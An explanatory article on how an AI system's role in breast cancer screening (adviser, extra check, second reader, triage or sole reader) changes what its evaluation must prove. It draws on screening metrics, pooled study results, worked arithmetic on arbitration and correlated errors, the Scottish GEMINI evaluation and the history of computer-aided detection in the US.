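# How a system's deployment role changes what its evaluation must prove

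## What jobs can AI do in cancer screening, and how is screening judged?

Breast cancer screening is the regular X-ray examination of women who have no symptoms, to find cancers while they are still small. Most high-income countries run organised programmes that invite every woman within a certain age range, and the great majority of the X-ray images, called mammograms, are normal. Traditionally, radiologists judge every image. Several companies now sell AI systems that score each mammogram for how likely it is to show cancer, and health services use these systems in different ways. In some clinics a radiologist uses the score as advice, while in others the AI replaces a second radiologist. Under some proposals, no radiologist sees the image at all. Stockholm and Copenhagen have already gone from two radiologists per image to one radiologist with AI, according to *Assessing the robustness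 of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings*. A system's role is the job it has in the screening process, including the human checks before and after it, and evidence that justifies one role may be of little use for another.

### From mammogram to diagnosis

England's National Health Service (NHS) invites women for a mammogram every three years from the age of 50 until they turn 71. A mammographer takes the X-rays, normally two views of each breast. Two readers later judge independently whether anything in the images looks suspicious. This is called double reading, and it is the usual practice in Europe. If neither reader finds anything, the woman gets a normal result and waits for her next invitation.

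If the readers disagree, the case goes to arbitration. Under Public Health England's *Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016), a third reader may decide alone or a small panel may discuss the case, and some services also arbitrate cases that both readers flagged. The guidance notes that an arbitrator can reduce needless recalls but cannot find more cancers. Images that both readers passed as normal never reach arbitration. An arbitrator can also dismiss a correct flag.

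Recall means an invitation to an assessment clinic. The NHS's *Clinical guidance for breast cancer screening assessment* prescribes further imaging (usually more mammography and ultrasound), a physical examination and, if the finding still looks significant, a needle biopsy. A pathologist examines the tissue, and a team meeting reviews every biopsy before agreeing what to do next. According to HEXI's *Breast Screening*, a University of Oxford page based on interviews with patients, the NHS recalls about 4 in every 100 screened women, and three out of four of the women recalled have nothing wrong. Being recalled can still be distressing, and the wait can be hard. One interviewee described the letter as "a big, big shock".

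In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, and radiologists recall far more women than in Europe. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives American recall rates of 10–12% per round, against European targets of roughly 3–7%. *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening* reports that, with standard digital mammography, 56% of American women screened every year and 38% of those screened every second year can expect at least one false alarm within ten years. The lack of a second reader probably doesn't fully explain the higher recall rates, since programmes also differ in starting age (40 to 50) and screening interval (one to three years), according to *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*. Not all European programmes use arbitration when readers disagree. *Impact of real-life use of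 artificial intelligence as support for human reading* describes screening in Córdoba, Spain, where two radiologists read every image and either one can recall the woman.

### The measures, in 10,000 women

Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2023), in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, collected 257,671 screening mammograms from Southern Denmark and traced which women had a cancer diagnosis at screening or within the following two years. Of every 10,000 women screened (counting each visit separately, since many women came twice), 79 had cancer and 9,921 did not. Ordinary double reading with arbitration led to the recall of 58 of the 79 and 208 of the 9,921. The other 21 women with cancer got a normal result, as did the other 9,713 without cancer.

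| Measure | What it counts | In 10,000 women | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall rate | Screened women invited back for tests | 266 of 10,000 | 2.7% |
| Cancer detection rate | Cancers found at screening | 57 | 5.7 per 1,000 |
| Interval cancer rate | Cancers found after screening and before the next screen | 22 | 2.2 per 1,000 |
| Sensitivity | Women with cancer whom the readers recalled | 58 of 79 | 73.9% |
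| Specificity | Women without cancer whom the readers did not recall | 9,713 of 9,921 | 97.9% |
| Positive predictive value | Recalled women who had cancer | 58 of 266 | 22.0% |
| Negative predictive value | Women with a normal result who had no cancer | 9,713 of 9,734 | 99.8% |

The percentages are calculated from the full counts, so some differ slightly from those calculated from the rounded numbers. The readers recalled 58 women with cancer, but the programme found only 57 cancers, because about one woman in 10,000 went to the clinic, left without a diagnosis, and later had an interval cancer.

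The negative predictive value of 99.8% is only slightly better than the 99.2% a system would score by declaring every mammogram normal, since 99.2% of the women had no cancer. Sensitivity is harder to inflate, and it shows what the second reader contributes. The first reader alone caught 63.7% of the cancers, about ten percentage points less than the whole double-reading process, at almost the same specificity (97.8%). Matching a single radiologist and matching double reading are therefore different standards for an AI.

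Nobody can calculate sensitivity on the day of the screen, because the missed cancers have yet to appear. Some of these interval cancers were visible on the screening image and others were not. At one of its settings, the AI in the Danish study flagged 139 of the 562 interval cancers, while the first reader flagged 39, but no clinic examined the women at the time to confirm that the AI had marked the right spot. *Test performance metrics for breast, cervical, colon, and lung cancer screening* (Selby, Sedki and colleagues, 2023) reports a guideline target of fewer than 0.75 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the first year after a screen and fewer than 1.25 in the second. The Danish counts give rates of 0.66 and 1.52, so even an established programme can miss the second-year target.

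The table leaves out overdiagnosis, which means finding a cancer that would never have troubled the woman in her lifetime, so that she is treated without benefit. Nobody can learn what a tumour would have done once surgeons have removed it, and researchers still disagree about how common overdiagnosis is, as *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* acknowledges. A higher cancer detection rate is therefore ambiguous, because the extra cancers might have surfaced as interval cancers or might have stayed harmless. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites as reassuring a large Swedish trial in which most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This somewhat eases the worry that AI mainly finds pre-invasive changes, but a slow-growing invasive tumour can be harmless too. A fall in interval cancers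 would be stronger evidence that AI is finding cancers that would otherwise have surfaced later.

An AI system gives each examination a score, and the threshold at which a score counts as suspicious is called the operating point. Elhakim and colleagues tested two operating points for Transpara, a commercial system that scores examinations from 0 to 10. At a threshold of 9.57, the AI alone matched the first reader's sensitivity and would have recalled 4.0% of the women. At 9.71, the recall rate was 2.7% and sensitivity fell from 63.7% to 58.6%. Raising the threshold by 0.14 points therefore removed about a third of the recalls but missed about one in twelve of the cancers the AI had caught. The threshold may also need to change when a system is used somewhere new. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's system needed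 recalibration when it ran on live cases at 12 NHS sites.

Many trials aim to show noninferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference, roughly the range of true values compatible with the data, and check that its unfavourable end stays inside the margin. "No significant difference" is a weaker finding, since a small study can easily miss a real loss. The Google evaluation used a 5% margin, and on 115,973 stored mammograms the AI's specificity of 94.3% was noninferior to the first reader's 95.2%. In 10,000 women, that gap is about 90 additional false alarms. A loss of the full margin would add nearly 500, more than twice the 208 that double reading produced in Denmark.

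### Six roles, in order of shrinking human checking

Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, sort the uses of AI into three families: an overlay on the image, an independent second reader, and triage. They divide each family by who reads and who decides. Their scheme, with the extra check added, gives six roles.

An AI used as a concurrent adviser shows its marks and score while the radiologist is reading. It replaces no reader, and readers can ignore it completely. In American single reading, one radiologist makes the final decision, without arbitration, as at the institution in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*. The AI can affect the result only through the reader, who may come to rely on it too heavily (automation bias).

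When AI is used as an extra check, two readers first judge the images as usual without seeing its output. The AI then checks the cases they passed as normal, and people review any it flags and make the decision. Because the AI checks only those cases, a low score cannot cancel a human decision to recall. In GEMINI, a Scottish evaluation reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), the AI flagged 1,345 women whom the readers had passed as normal. Reviewers recalled 55 of them, and 11 had cancer.

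As second reader, the AI replaces one of the two people who read each image. The other person still reads every image, and a human arbitrator normally settles disagreements, so people can overrule any flag the AI raises. If the AI and the human reader miss the same cancer, no one else checks the image. Some versions drop arbitration and recall the woman whenever either reader flags her.

In allocation triage, the AI's score determines whether one person or two read the image. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, one person read images scored 1 to 9 and two people read those with the top score of 10. The single reader can still recall a woman with a low score, but nobody reviews the decision to withhold the second reader. Allocation triage comes after the second-reader role in the order because the AI now controls how much checking each image receives. Sossavi and colleagues list 44% fewer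 initial readings for MASAI and 50% fewer for most second-reader designs, so allocation triage does not clearly reduce readings by more.

In rule-out triage, women whose images score below a threshold get a normal result that no person has checked, and one or two readers examine the remaining images. In the studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, the share of examinations with no human reading ranged from about 20% to 70%. No reader can overrule a wrong "normal" result for these women, so the error is discovered when symptoms appear or at the next screen. Some designs, which the review calls decision referral, also let the AI recall the highest-scoring women directly.

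When AI is the sole reader, it decides on every image. At the assessment clinic, clinicians see only the women it recalled, so they can clear a woman recalled unnecessarily but cannot catch a cancer the AI missed. Four of the reviewed studies tested AI in this role as a technical benchmark. Sossavi and colleagues excluded those results from their pooled figures because they judged that the results had no direct counterpart in clinical practice.

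### Pooled results by role

The review combines 13 studies covering about 1.03 million screening examinations. It uses the risk ratio, which is the rate with AI divided by the rate without it, so 1 means no change.

| Use of AI | Studies | Cancer detection: risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Recall: risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concurrent adviser | 2 | 1.31 (0.90–1.91) | 0.97 (0.72–1.31) |
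| Second reader | 6 | 0.98 (0.92–1.05) | 1.12 (0.90–1.39) |
| Triage of all kinds | 5 | 1.02 (0.98–1.07) | 0.89 (0.82–0.96) |
| All uses | 13 | 1.01 (0.96–1.07) | 1.00 (0.88–1.15) |

Only the interval for recalls under triage excludes 1, with recalls about 11% lower. For the second reader, the detection interval of 0.92 to 1.05 is consistent with anything from five fewer to three more cancers when double reading would find 57. The recall estimate for that role is so imprecise partly because one Munich study recalled anyone flagged by either reader, without arbitration, and its recall rate rose from 13.4% to as much as 25.4%.

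The triage row combines MASAI, where a person read every image, with four studies in which some images had no human reader. MASAI found 20% more cancers than its control group, while the other four ranged from 5% fewer to 3% more. Sossavi and colleagues observe that the thresholds in the triage studies were chosen to preserve the programme's past sensitivity. Ratios near 1 are therefore partly a product of the design, and the row does not measure how safe rule-out triage is. The table has no row for AI as an extra check. The closest study, a version of the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study with two radiologists plus AI, was left out of the pooled analysis to avoid counting the same women twice.

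Sossavi and colleagues class 11 of the 13 studies as retrospective. Nine of these ran the AI on stored mammograms and worked out what would have happened, and two compared a clinic before and after it introduced AI. Only MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD were prospective. When researchers rerun old images, the AI can't change how radiologists read them, and no clinic examines the women whom only the AI flagged. Researchers also have to invent arbitration decisions. In one of the nine studies, Elhakim and colleagues simulated an arbitrator about as accurate as the real one, which assumes that people would handle an AI's flags as well as they handle a colleague's. Three of the 13 studies also used a different baseline, comparing AI with one reader instead of two.

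### What a record without failures can prove

Small studies sometimes find that the AI missed nothing. The rule of three estimates how high the true failure rate could still be. If no failures occur in *n* cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this rule for samples larger than 30. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

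Suppose a service follows up 1,000 women whose images the AI ruled out and finds no cancer in any of them. The true rate of missed cancers could still be as high as 3 per 1,000. Danish double reading missed 21 cancers among 9,734 women with normal results, or about 2.2 per 1,000, so this result would not show that the AI is as safe as the people it would replace. Showing that would take about 1,400 women with no cancers found. Matching the Danish rate is also a low standard, because the images the AI scores as least suspicious should have a much lower cancer rate than average.

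It is also easy to pick the wrong *n*. In one GEMINI simulation, the AI replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a mammogram was normal, and the process still found all 106 cancers that routine reading had found. Only those cancers could have been lost, so *n* is 106, not the 10,889 women in the study. The upper limit on the share of cancers lost is 2.8%, or 3.6% for the 83 invasive cancers alone. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists apply the rule to subgroups in the same way.

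The arithmetic is valid only if any failure would have been noticed. In screening, noticing a failure can take until the next round, and de Vries and colleagues did not yet have the three years of follow-up needed to identify interval cancers.

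## Why does the same system need different proof for each job?

How well a screening programme works with an AI depends on the AI's role as well as its accuracy. Researchers in Malmö, Sweden, took 14,772 three-dimensional mammograms that radiologists had already double-read and simulated two roles for the AI system Transpara. In the figures that Sossavi and colleagues collected, double reading found about 127 cancers and recalled about 532 women. If Transpara had ruled out roughly half of the examinations and two people had read the rest, the programme would have found 121 cancers and recalled 415 women. With Transpara as second reader, it would have found 120 cancers and recalled 561 women. Both simulations used the same women, images and software, so the gap of almost 150 recalls came from the AI's place in the pathway and the threshold chosen for that role.

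The evaluation must therefore show how well the whole pathway performs. The AI's sensitivity and specificity affect that performance differently in each role, so a study can measure both very precisely and still not show how well the pathway works.

### Replacement, triage and add-on

Medical researchers dealt with this problem before AI reached the clinic. *Comparative accuracy* (Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues, BMJ, 2006) argued that researchers should compare a new test with the existing pathway, and that the right comparison depends on which of three roles the test will have. A replacement takes over from an existing test, as magnetic resonance imaging did from an older X-ray technique for spinal cord injuries. Doctors use a triage test before the existing test to decide who needs it. For example, the Ottawa ankle rules, a simple decision aid, spare patients an X-ray when a fracture is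 unlikely. An add-on comes after the existing tests, often for a subgroup. For example, doctors may reserve an expensive PET scan for cancer patients in whom ultrasound and CT found no spread.

A triage test can be less accurate than the test it precedes and still be useful, because its job is to spare people a costlier or more unpleasant test. Researchers need to know how many sick patients it turns away and how many of the later tests it avoids. For an add-on test, they need to know how many extra cases it finds and how many extra false alarms it causes. A replacement has to match the old test on both missed cases and false alarms.

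The framework is still in use. *Targeted test evaluation* adds a fourth role for tests that create a pathway where none existed, such as the first screening programme for a disease. *Addressing the need for economic modelling* asks researchers to state a test's role and the rule for combining it with other tests, and suggests that they report how strongly the test results are correlated.

Most of the jobs in breast screening fit the original three roles. The extra check is an add-on, and rule-out triage is triage in the BMJ article's sense. A second reader replaces one component of the pathway, while a sole reader replaces all the human reading. Allocation triage fits less neatly, because every woman still gets the existing test (a human reading) and the AI determines only how much of it she gets. The concurrent adviser hardly fits, because it changes how the radiologist performs the existing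 test.

### The second reader and the arbitrators

Take a service that arbitrates only disagreements. It recalls every woman with cancer whom both readers flag. If its arbitrators also recall a share *a* of those whom only one reader flags, then:

pathway sensitivity = P(both flag) + *a* × P(only one flags)

Suppose that each human reader catches 75% of cancers, the AI catches 80%, their errors are independent, and *a*, the share of cancers flagged by only one reader that the pathway still finds, is 0.7. With two human readers, both flag 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of cancers and exactly one flags another 37.5%, so the pathway finds 56.25 + 0.7 × 37.5 = 82.5%. If the AI replaces one of them, both readers flag 0.75 × 0.80 = 60%, the human alone flags 15% and the AI alone flags 20%, so the pathway finds 60 + 0.7 × 35 = 84.5%. Replacing a reader with an AI that catches five percentage points more cancers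 therefore raises the pathway's detection rate by two points.

This calculation assumes that arbitrators treat the AI's flags like a colleague's. If they keep 70% of the cancers that only the person flagged but 40% of those that only the AI flagged, the pathway finds 60 + 10.5 + 8 = 78.5% of cancers. That is four percentage points lower than with two people, even though the AI is as accurate as before. With these numbers, arbitrators have to keep at least 60% of the cancers that only the AI flagged for the new pathway to match the old one.

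Some evidence suggests that arbitrators treat the two kinds of flag differently. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports on consensus meetings in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study. The meetings recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by a single radiologist, and 3.4% of those recalled were found to have cancer. They recalled only 4.6% of the women flagged by the AI alone, but 22% of those recalled were found to have cancer. That is about 5 cancers per 1,000 flags for a single radiologist and 10 for the AI, even though the meetings recalled the AI's cases a third as often. These figures don't give *a*, since some of the women who weren't recalled may also have had cancer. In an NHS experiment with stored images, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) found that arbitration reduced the AI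 pathway's lead in sensitivity from 9.7 percentage points to 1.2.

It also matters which person the AI replaces. In the Danish simulation *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, the second readers were more experienced and more accurate than the first readers. With the same AI at the same threshold, replacing the second reader was worse for cancer detection than replacing the first, although it led to fewer recalls than ordinary double reading.

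### When the AI and the reader miss the same cancers

It is optimistic to assume that two readers make independent errors, because some cancers are hard for anyone to see. Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI model shows success in breast cancer screening*, quotes the researcher Sarah Verboom, whose team found that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations about which an AI was uncertain. A screening programme needs a second reader for the cases that the first one missed, but shared errors make a second test less sensitive among those cases, as *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains.

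Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, use a stool test for bowel cancer to show how much correlated errors can reduce the benefit of repeating a test. A single test had a sensitivity of 90%. If errors were independent, testing twice and acting on either positive result would catch 99% of cancers. With a moderate correlation of 0.5, it would catch 94.5%. In the actual patients, the second test found no additional cancers, though only ten of them had cancer.

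The formula can account for this overlap, which *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* expresses as a covariance, *c*. Among women with cancer, the chance that both readers flag is the product of their sensitivities plus *c*. The chance that only the first flags falls by *c*, and so does the chance that only the second does. Pathway sensitivity therefore changes by *c* − 2*ac*, or *c* × (1 − 2*a*). When *a* is 0.7, each percentage point of covariance lowers pathway sensitivity by 0.4 points.

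In the worked example, the covariance *c* can be anywhere from 0 to 0.15 if the correlation is positive. At 0.15, the AI flags every cancer that the person flags plus another 5% of all cancers. A value of 0.05 is enough to reduce the new pathway's sensitivity from 84.5% to 82.5%, the same as for two people with independent errors. The AI still catches 80% of all cancers, but only 60% of those that the reader missed. Two people's errors also overlap. If both pairs are halfway to their maximum covariance, two people find 78.75% of cancers and a person with AI finds 81.5%, so the AI's lead is slightly larger than it was with independent errors. The case for an AI second reader therefore depends partly on whether the AI's misses overlap with the reader's more or less than another radiologist's would. Researchers can check this with a simple table of who flagged which cancers, which Fanshawe and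 colleagues recommend publishing.

The effect reverses when *a* falls below 0.5, meaning that arbitrators keep less than half of the disputed cancers. Correlated readers then do better, because the cancers they both flag skip arbitration. With such arbitrators, two equally good readers would also find fewer cancers together than either would alone.

### The same AI in the other roles

As an extra check, the AI can only add to the cancers that double reading finds, provided the readers work as carefully as before. The gain in sensitivity is the share of all cancers that the readers miss and the AI flags, multiplied by the share of those that the reviewers recall. In the example, double reading misses 17.5% of cancers and an independent AI flags 80% of them, or 14% of all cancers. If reviewers recall 40% of these, the pathway's sensitivity rises by 5.6 percentage points to 88.1%. An AI with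 lower overall sensitivity could do better in this role if it flagged more of the cancers that readers miss.

For a concurrent adviser in a single-reader programme, the result depends on how the reader reacts to the AI. The AI's marks can lead the reader to catch cancers he or she would have missed, but the absence of a mark can lead the reader to pass a cancer he or she would have flagged. Suppose the reader alone would flag 75% of cancers, the AI marks a further 20% that the reader would miss, and the AI leaves unmarked 15% that the reader would flag. If the reader accepts half of the marks on missed cancers and drops a tenth of the unmarked cancers, sensitivity is 75 + 0.5 × 20 − 0.1 × 15 = 83.5%. Measuring the AI's accuracy alone does not show how often the reader will accept its marks or drop cancers it left unmarked.

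Allocation triage sends high-risk images to two readers and the rest to one. If the AI puts 80% of cancers in the high-risk group and its scores don't influence how people read, the pathway finds 0.8 × 82.5% (the sensitivity of double reading) + 0.2 × 75% (single reading) = 81% of cancers, slightly less than double reading for everyone. Removing a reader from some images cannot raise sensitivity if the second reader was helping to find cancers. But in MASAI, readers with AI found more cancers than the control group, presumably because of how they used the AI's scores and marks. A simulation that leaves the original human judgements unchanged cannot reproduce that gain.

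In rule-out triage, the loss is the share of cancers that the AI clears but readers would have found. Suppose that, of 1,000 women with cancer, the AI sends 950 to the readers and clears 50, so its sensitivity at this threshold is 95%. The loss depends on which 50 it clears. If the AI's errors are independent of the readers', double reading would have found about 41 of the 50, and pathway sensitivity falls from 82.5% to 78.4%. If readers would have missed all 50 anyway, nothing is lost.

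An AI that misses the same cases as human readers is therefore a worse second reader but a safer rule-out tool. Fanshawe and colleagues give the general rule that correlated misses reduce sensitivity when a positive result on either test is enough, and increase it when both tests must be positive. Rule-out requires two positives, because a woman reaches the clinic only if the AI passes her image to human readers and they recall her. Arbitration lies between the two rules, with *a* = 1 equivalent to requiring either positive and *a* = 0 to requiring both.

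When the AI is the sole reader, the pathway's sensitivity is the AI's own. In the example this is 80%, which is better than either radiologist but worse than two radiologists with arbitration. All of the AI's false alarms also lead to recalls. Suppose that a person and an AI each flag 5% of healthy women, again independently, and that arbitrators recall a fifth of the disputed cases. Both readers flag 0.25% and exactly one flags 9.5%, so the pathway recalls 0.25 + 0.2 × 9.5 = 2.15% of healthy women to the clinic, compared with 5% when the AI reads alone at the same threshold.

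### GEMINI: one AI in 17 workflows

The Scottish GEMINI evaluation tested much of this with one AI system, Mia, on 10,889 women screened in and around Aberdeen in 2023. Before collecting any data, De Vries and colleagues specified 17 ways of using Mia and chose the one they considered most important, so they could not try many workflows and then present the most flattering one as the plan. Some of the researchers worked for Mia's developer, but the Scottish team analysed the results in a secure workspace that the company could not access.

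Every woman had ordinary double reading, and neither the readers nor the arbitrator could see the AI's output. Only the extra check ran live, with two or three senior readers reviewing each additional AI flag with the AI's marks visible. The other workflows were simulated, some using results from the live check.

Of the 17 workflows, two were extra checks, ten were combinations, and five used the AI as a part-time second reader. In some of these five, the AI replaced the human second reader only when its result and the first reader's were both normal. In the others, it also did so when both results were to recall the woman. The paper calls these workflows triage, but at least one person reads every image in all of them. De Vries and colleagues used four operating points, from 1 (fewest flags) to 4 (most flags). The table compares the main results with those of routine double reading, assuming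 that one person reviews each additional flag.

| Workflow (operating point) | Evidence | Cancers detected | Recalls | Human readings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra check (2) | Live | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% |
| Extra check (1) | Simulated | +9.4% | +9.3% | +4% |
| AI replaces second reader when both say normal (3) | Simulated | No change | −12.2% | −37% |
| AI replaces second reader whenever it agrees with the first (1) | Simulated | −0.9% | −5.8% | −44% |
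| Main workflow: replacement when both say normal (3), plus extra check (2) | Part live, part simulated | +10.4% | −0.8% | −31% |
| Three other combinations | Wholly or partly simulated | +8.5% to +9.4% | −2.9% to −5.6% | −33% to −36% |
| Six remaining combinations | Wholly or partly simulated | +6.6% to +10.4% | +2.7% to +12.0% | −19% to −40% |

The AI increases recalls and work in the first row and reduces both in the third. The main workflow combines the two. The live check added 55 recalls to roughly 487, and the simulated replacement would have removed about 59. The workflow also uses a different operating point for each job. The setting has to be more sensitive when the AI's "normal" removes a human reader, because a missed cancer has serious consequences. A stricter setting saves work when the AI's flag only leads to another review.

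The live result is good evidence that an extra check can find cancers in an ordinary NHS service. Seven of the 11 additional cancers were invasive and four were pre-invasive. For four of the 11 women, one routine reader had wanted a recall but an arbitrator had decided against it. The senior readers dismissed nearly all of Mia's additional flags, more than half of them because earlier mammograms, which Mia could not use, showed no notable change. De Vries and colleagues had told the senior readers to recall women with subtle changes as well as clearly suspicious ones, and a panel with other instructions might recall fewer of the women whose cancers Mia flagged.

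The evidence for the simulated workload savings is weaker. In the third row, the AI's flag only brings back the human second reader, who would have read the image anyway. Detection can therefore at best match that of routine reading, and in the simulation it did. But the first readers in Aberdeen knew that a colleague would look at every image. In the simulated pathway, they would know that the AI might be the only other check, which could make them more careful, or less careful if they came to trust it. Second readers would have roughly three-quarters fewer images to read, all flagged by the first reader or the AI, and they may read these differently from a set of mostly unremarkable images. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully assess such changes and that their simulations assume workload has no effect on performance.

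The 31% saving also assumes that one person reviews each additional flag. The panels that found the 11 cancers had two or three members, and the saving falls to 25% with two reviewers and 19% with three. Mia's exclusion criteria ruled out about a tenth of the women whose images reached it. Those women would still need two human readers, which reduces the 31% saving to about 28% across the whole service. All these figures count readings rather than time, but about 90% of the additional reviews took no longer than an ordinary reading.

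Running the system live revealed problems that a study of stored images could have missed. Images from 4,992 women never reached the AI because an old coding error logged staff out after 30 minutes of inactivity. The developer had also recommended recalibrating the AI, Mia, before the start, but the hospital had no time. Mia then flagged 14.6% of women at operating point 2, compared with 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site.

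### Which study can answer which question

The formulas also show what each kind of study has to measure. A retrospective simulation on stored mammograms can measure how often the AI and the original readers flagged the same cancers and how many cancers the AI would have ruled out. Because it can do this at every possible threshold, on hundreds of thousands of examinations with interval cancers already known, it is the natural way to reject poor systems and choose an operating point. It cannot measure *a* for the AI's flags unless people actually arbitrate them. According to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, such simulations may also underestimate how much arbitration a service will need.

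In a paired design, every image goes through both pathways, so researchers can compare cancer detection without knowing the total number of cancers. That total is the denominator of both sensitivities, so it cancels out when researchers divide one by the other. Bossuyt and colleagues describe a study comparing two tests for cervical disease, in which doctors did the definitive examination only on women who were positive on at least one test. That was enough to compare the tests' true and false positives, but not to calculate either test's sensitivity. In breast screening, the comparison also depends on how well arbitration works. If people dismiss the AI's correct flags, the women never reach the clinic and their cancers are not counted as AI detections.

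Bossuyt and colleagues note that, for an add-on test, researchers need to examine only the patients whom the existing tests cleared and the new test flagged. GEMINI's extra check nearly followed this design, but clinics examined only the women whom the reviewers recalled. For triage, the informative patients are those whom the new test clears and the existing test flags. A screening service can identify them by running the AI without acting on its results while people read every image as usual. Rule-out triage would have missed any cancer that people find in a woman whom the AI would have ruled out. Routine care supplies the biopsies.

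Pairing also allows smaller studies. De Vries and colleagues calculated that 65 cancers would give them a 91.5% chance of showing that their main workflow's detection rate was noninferior to the routine rate, with a margin of 10% of the routine rate. By the usual approximation for comparing two rates, a trial with separate groups would need well over a thousand cancers in each group to do the same, because the number of cancers differs between groups by chance. MASAI included more than 105,000 women, according to Topol's *Why All Mammograms Should Incorporate A.I*.

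Two problems still require randomised trials, in which chance decides which pathway a woman's images go through. First, Bossuyt and colleagues recommend such trials when one test interferes with the other, and an AI that shows its marks to radiologists interferes with their reading by design. A radiologist who has seen the marks can't reread the image without that knowledge. Second, a paired study can't show how many interval cancers would have occurred under the new pathway alone, because a woman whom either pathway flags may be recalled and treated before her cancer can surface. Randomisation creates comparable groups, one screened only through the new pathway and the other only through the old.

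A randomised trial usually tests one AI system in one or two workflows, and its result applies to the whole combination of software, threshold, instructions and readers. A service that copies only the software after a successful trial is therefore adopting only part of what was tested. If detection falls in a trial, the overall result may not show whether the AI missed the cancers or people dismissed its flags. Simulations and paired studies are therefore useful even when only a randomised trial can answer the question conclusively.

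| Role | Claim to prove | Design able to prove it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concurrent adviser | Readers who see the AI's output find more cancers without too many more recalls, or as many cancers with fewer recalls | Randomised trial in live screening |
| Extra check | The additional cancers justify the additional reviews and recalls | Paired design with live review of the AI's flags; randomised trial for the effect on interval cancers |
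| Second reader | One person, the AI and the arbitrators together do no worse than two people and the arbitrators | Paired design with live arbitration of both sets of flags; randomised trial for changes in reader behaviour and interval cancers |
| Allocation triage | Readers who work with the AI's scores, some alone and some in pairs, do no worse than two readers for every image | Randomised trial |
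| Rule-out triage | People would have found very few cancers among the images that nobody reads, and they read the remaining images at least as well as before | Large paired design with silent running for the first part; randomised trial for the second part and for interval cancers |
| Sole reader | The AI alone matches the whole double-reading pathway, arbitration included, on both missed cancers and false alarms | Paired design in which clinics assess every woman the AI flags, then a randomised trial that counts interval cancers |

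## What must be shown when AI advises a reader who decides?

An AI adviser can affect the result only through the radiologist, so its evaluation must show that radiologists find more cancers, or cause fewer false alarms, with the tool than without it. Measuring the software's own accuracy can't show that, and neither can a laboratory experiment if radiologists behave differently in the clinic.

### Computer-aided detection in the United States

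Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it for mammography in 1998, after promising studies on selected test mammograms. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports a later experiment of this kind, in which 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 earlier mammograms of women who went on to have an interval cancer. With CAD, they identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings, up from 32.2% without it, but they also recalled 23.9% of the women without cancer, up from 16.9%.

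About a quarter of those cases had cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in ordinary screening. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) estimate that when cancer is this rare, CAD would, on the most optimistic view, raise sensitivity by 20% and find about one more cancer for every 1,000 women screened. To find that cancer, radiologists would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks.

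Clinics adopted CAD anyway. In 2001 American radiologists used it for less than 5% of screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurance for older people, increased its payment for CAD, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Lehman and colleagues put the national cost at over $400 million a year.

The first large study of CAD in everyday use appeared in 2007. Joshua Fenton and colleagues analysed 429,345 mammograms from 43 clinics in three states. Seven of the clinics began using CAD between 1998 and 2002, after which their specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but chance could explain the difference, since only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer. These clinics found 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before CAD and 4.20 after. Fenton's team estimated that CAD caused about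 157 recalls for each additional cancer found. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, a second study in 2011 also found more recalls and no gain in sensitivity.

AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* reports on a 2008 study with a different result, in which CAD helped single readers find more cancers with only a small increase in recalls. Fenton's first study also covered radiologists who were new to CAD and still reading film. A randomised British trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), couldn't settle the American question because it compared one reader using CAD with two readers.

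Lehman and colleagues addressed the objections about film and inexperience. They compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, by 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations either way, although more of those found with CAD were pre-invasive. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference. The study gives no sign of a benefit, but it doesn't rule out a modest one, because the confidence interval allows for detection up to about 15% higher or lower.

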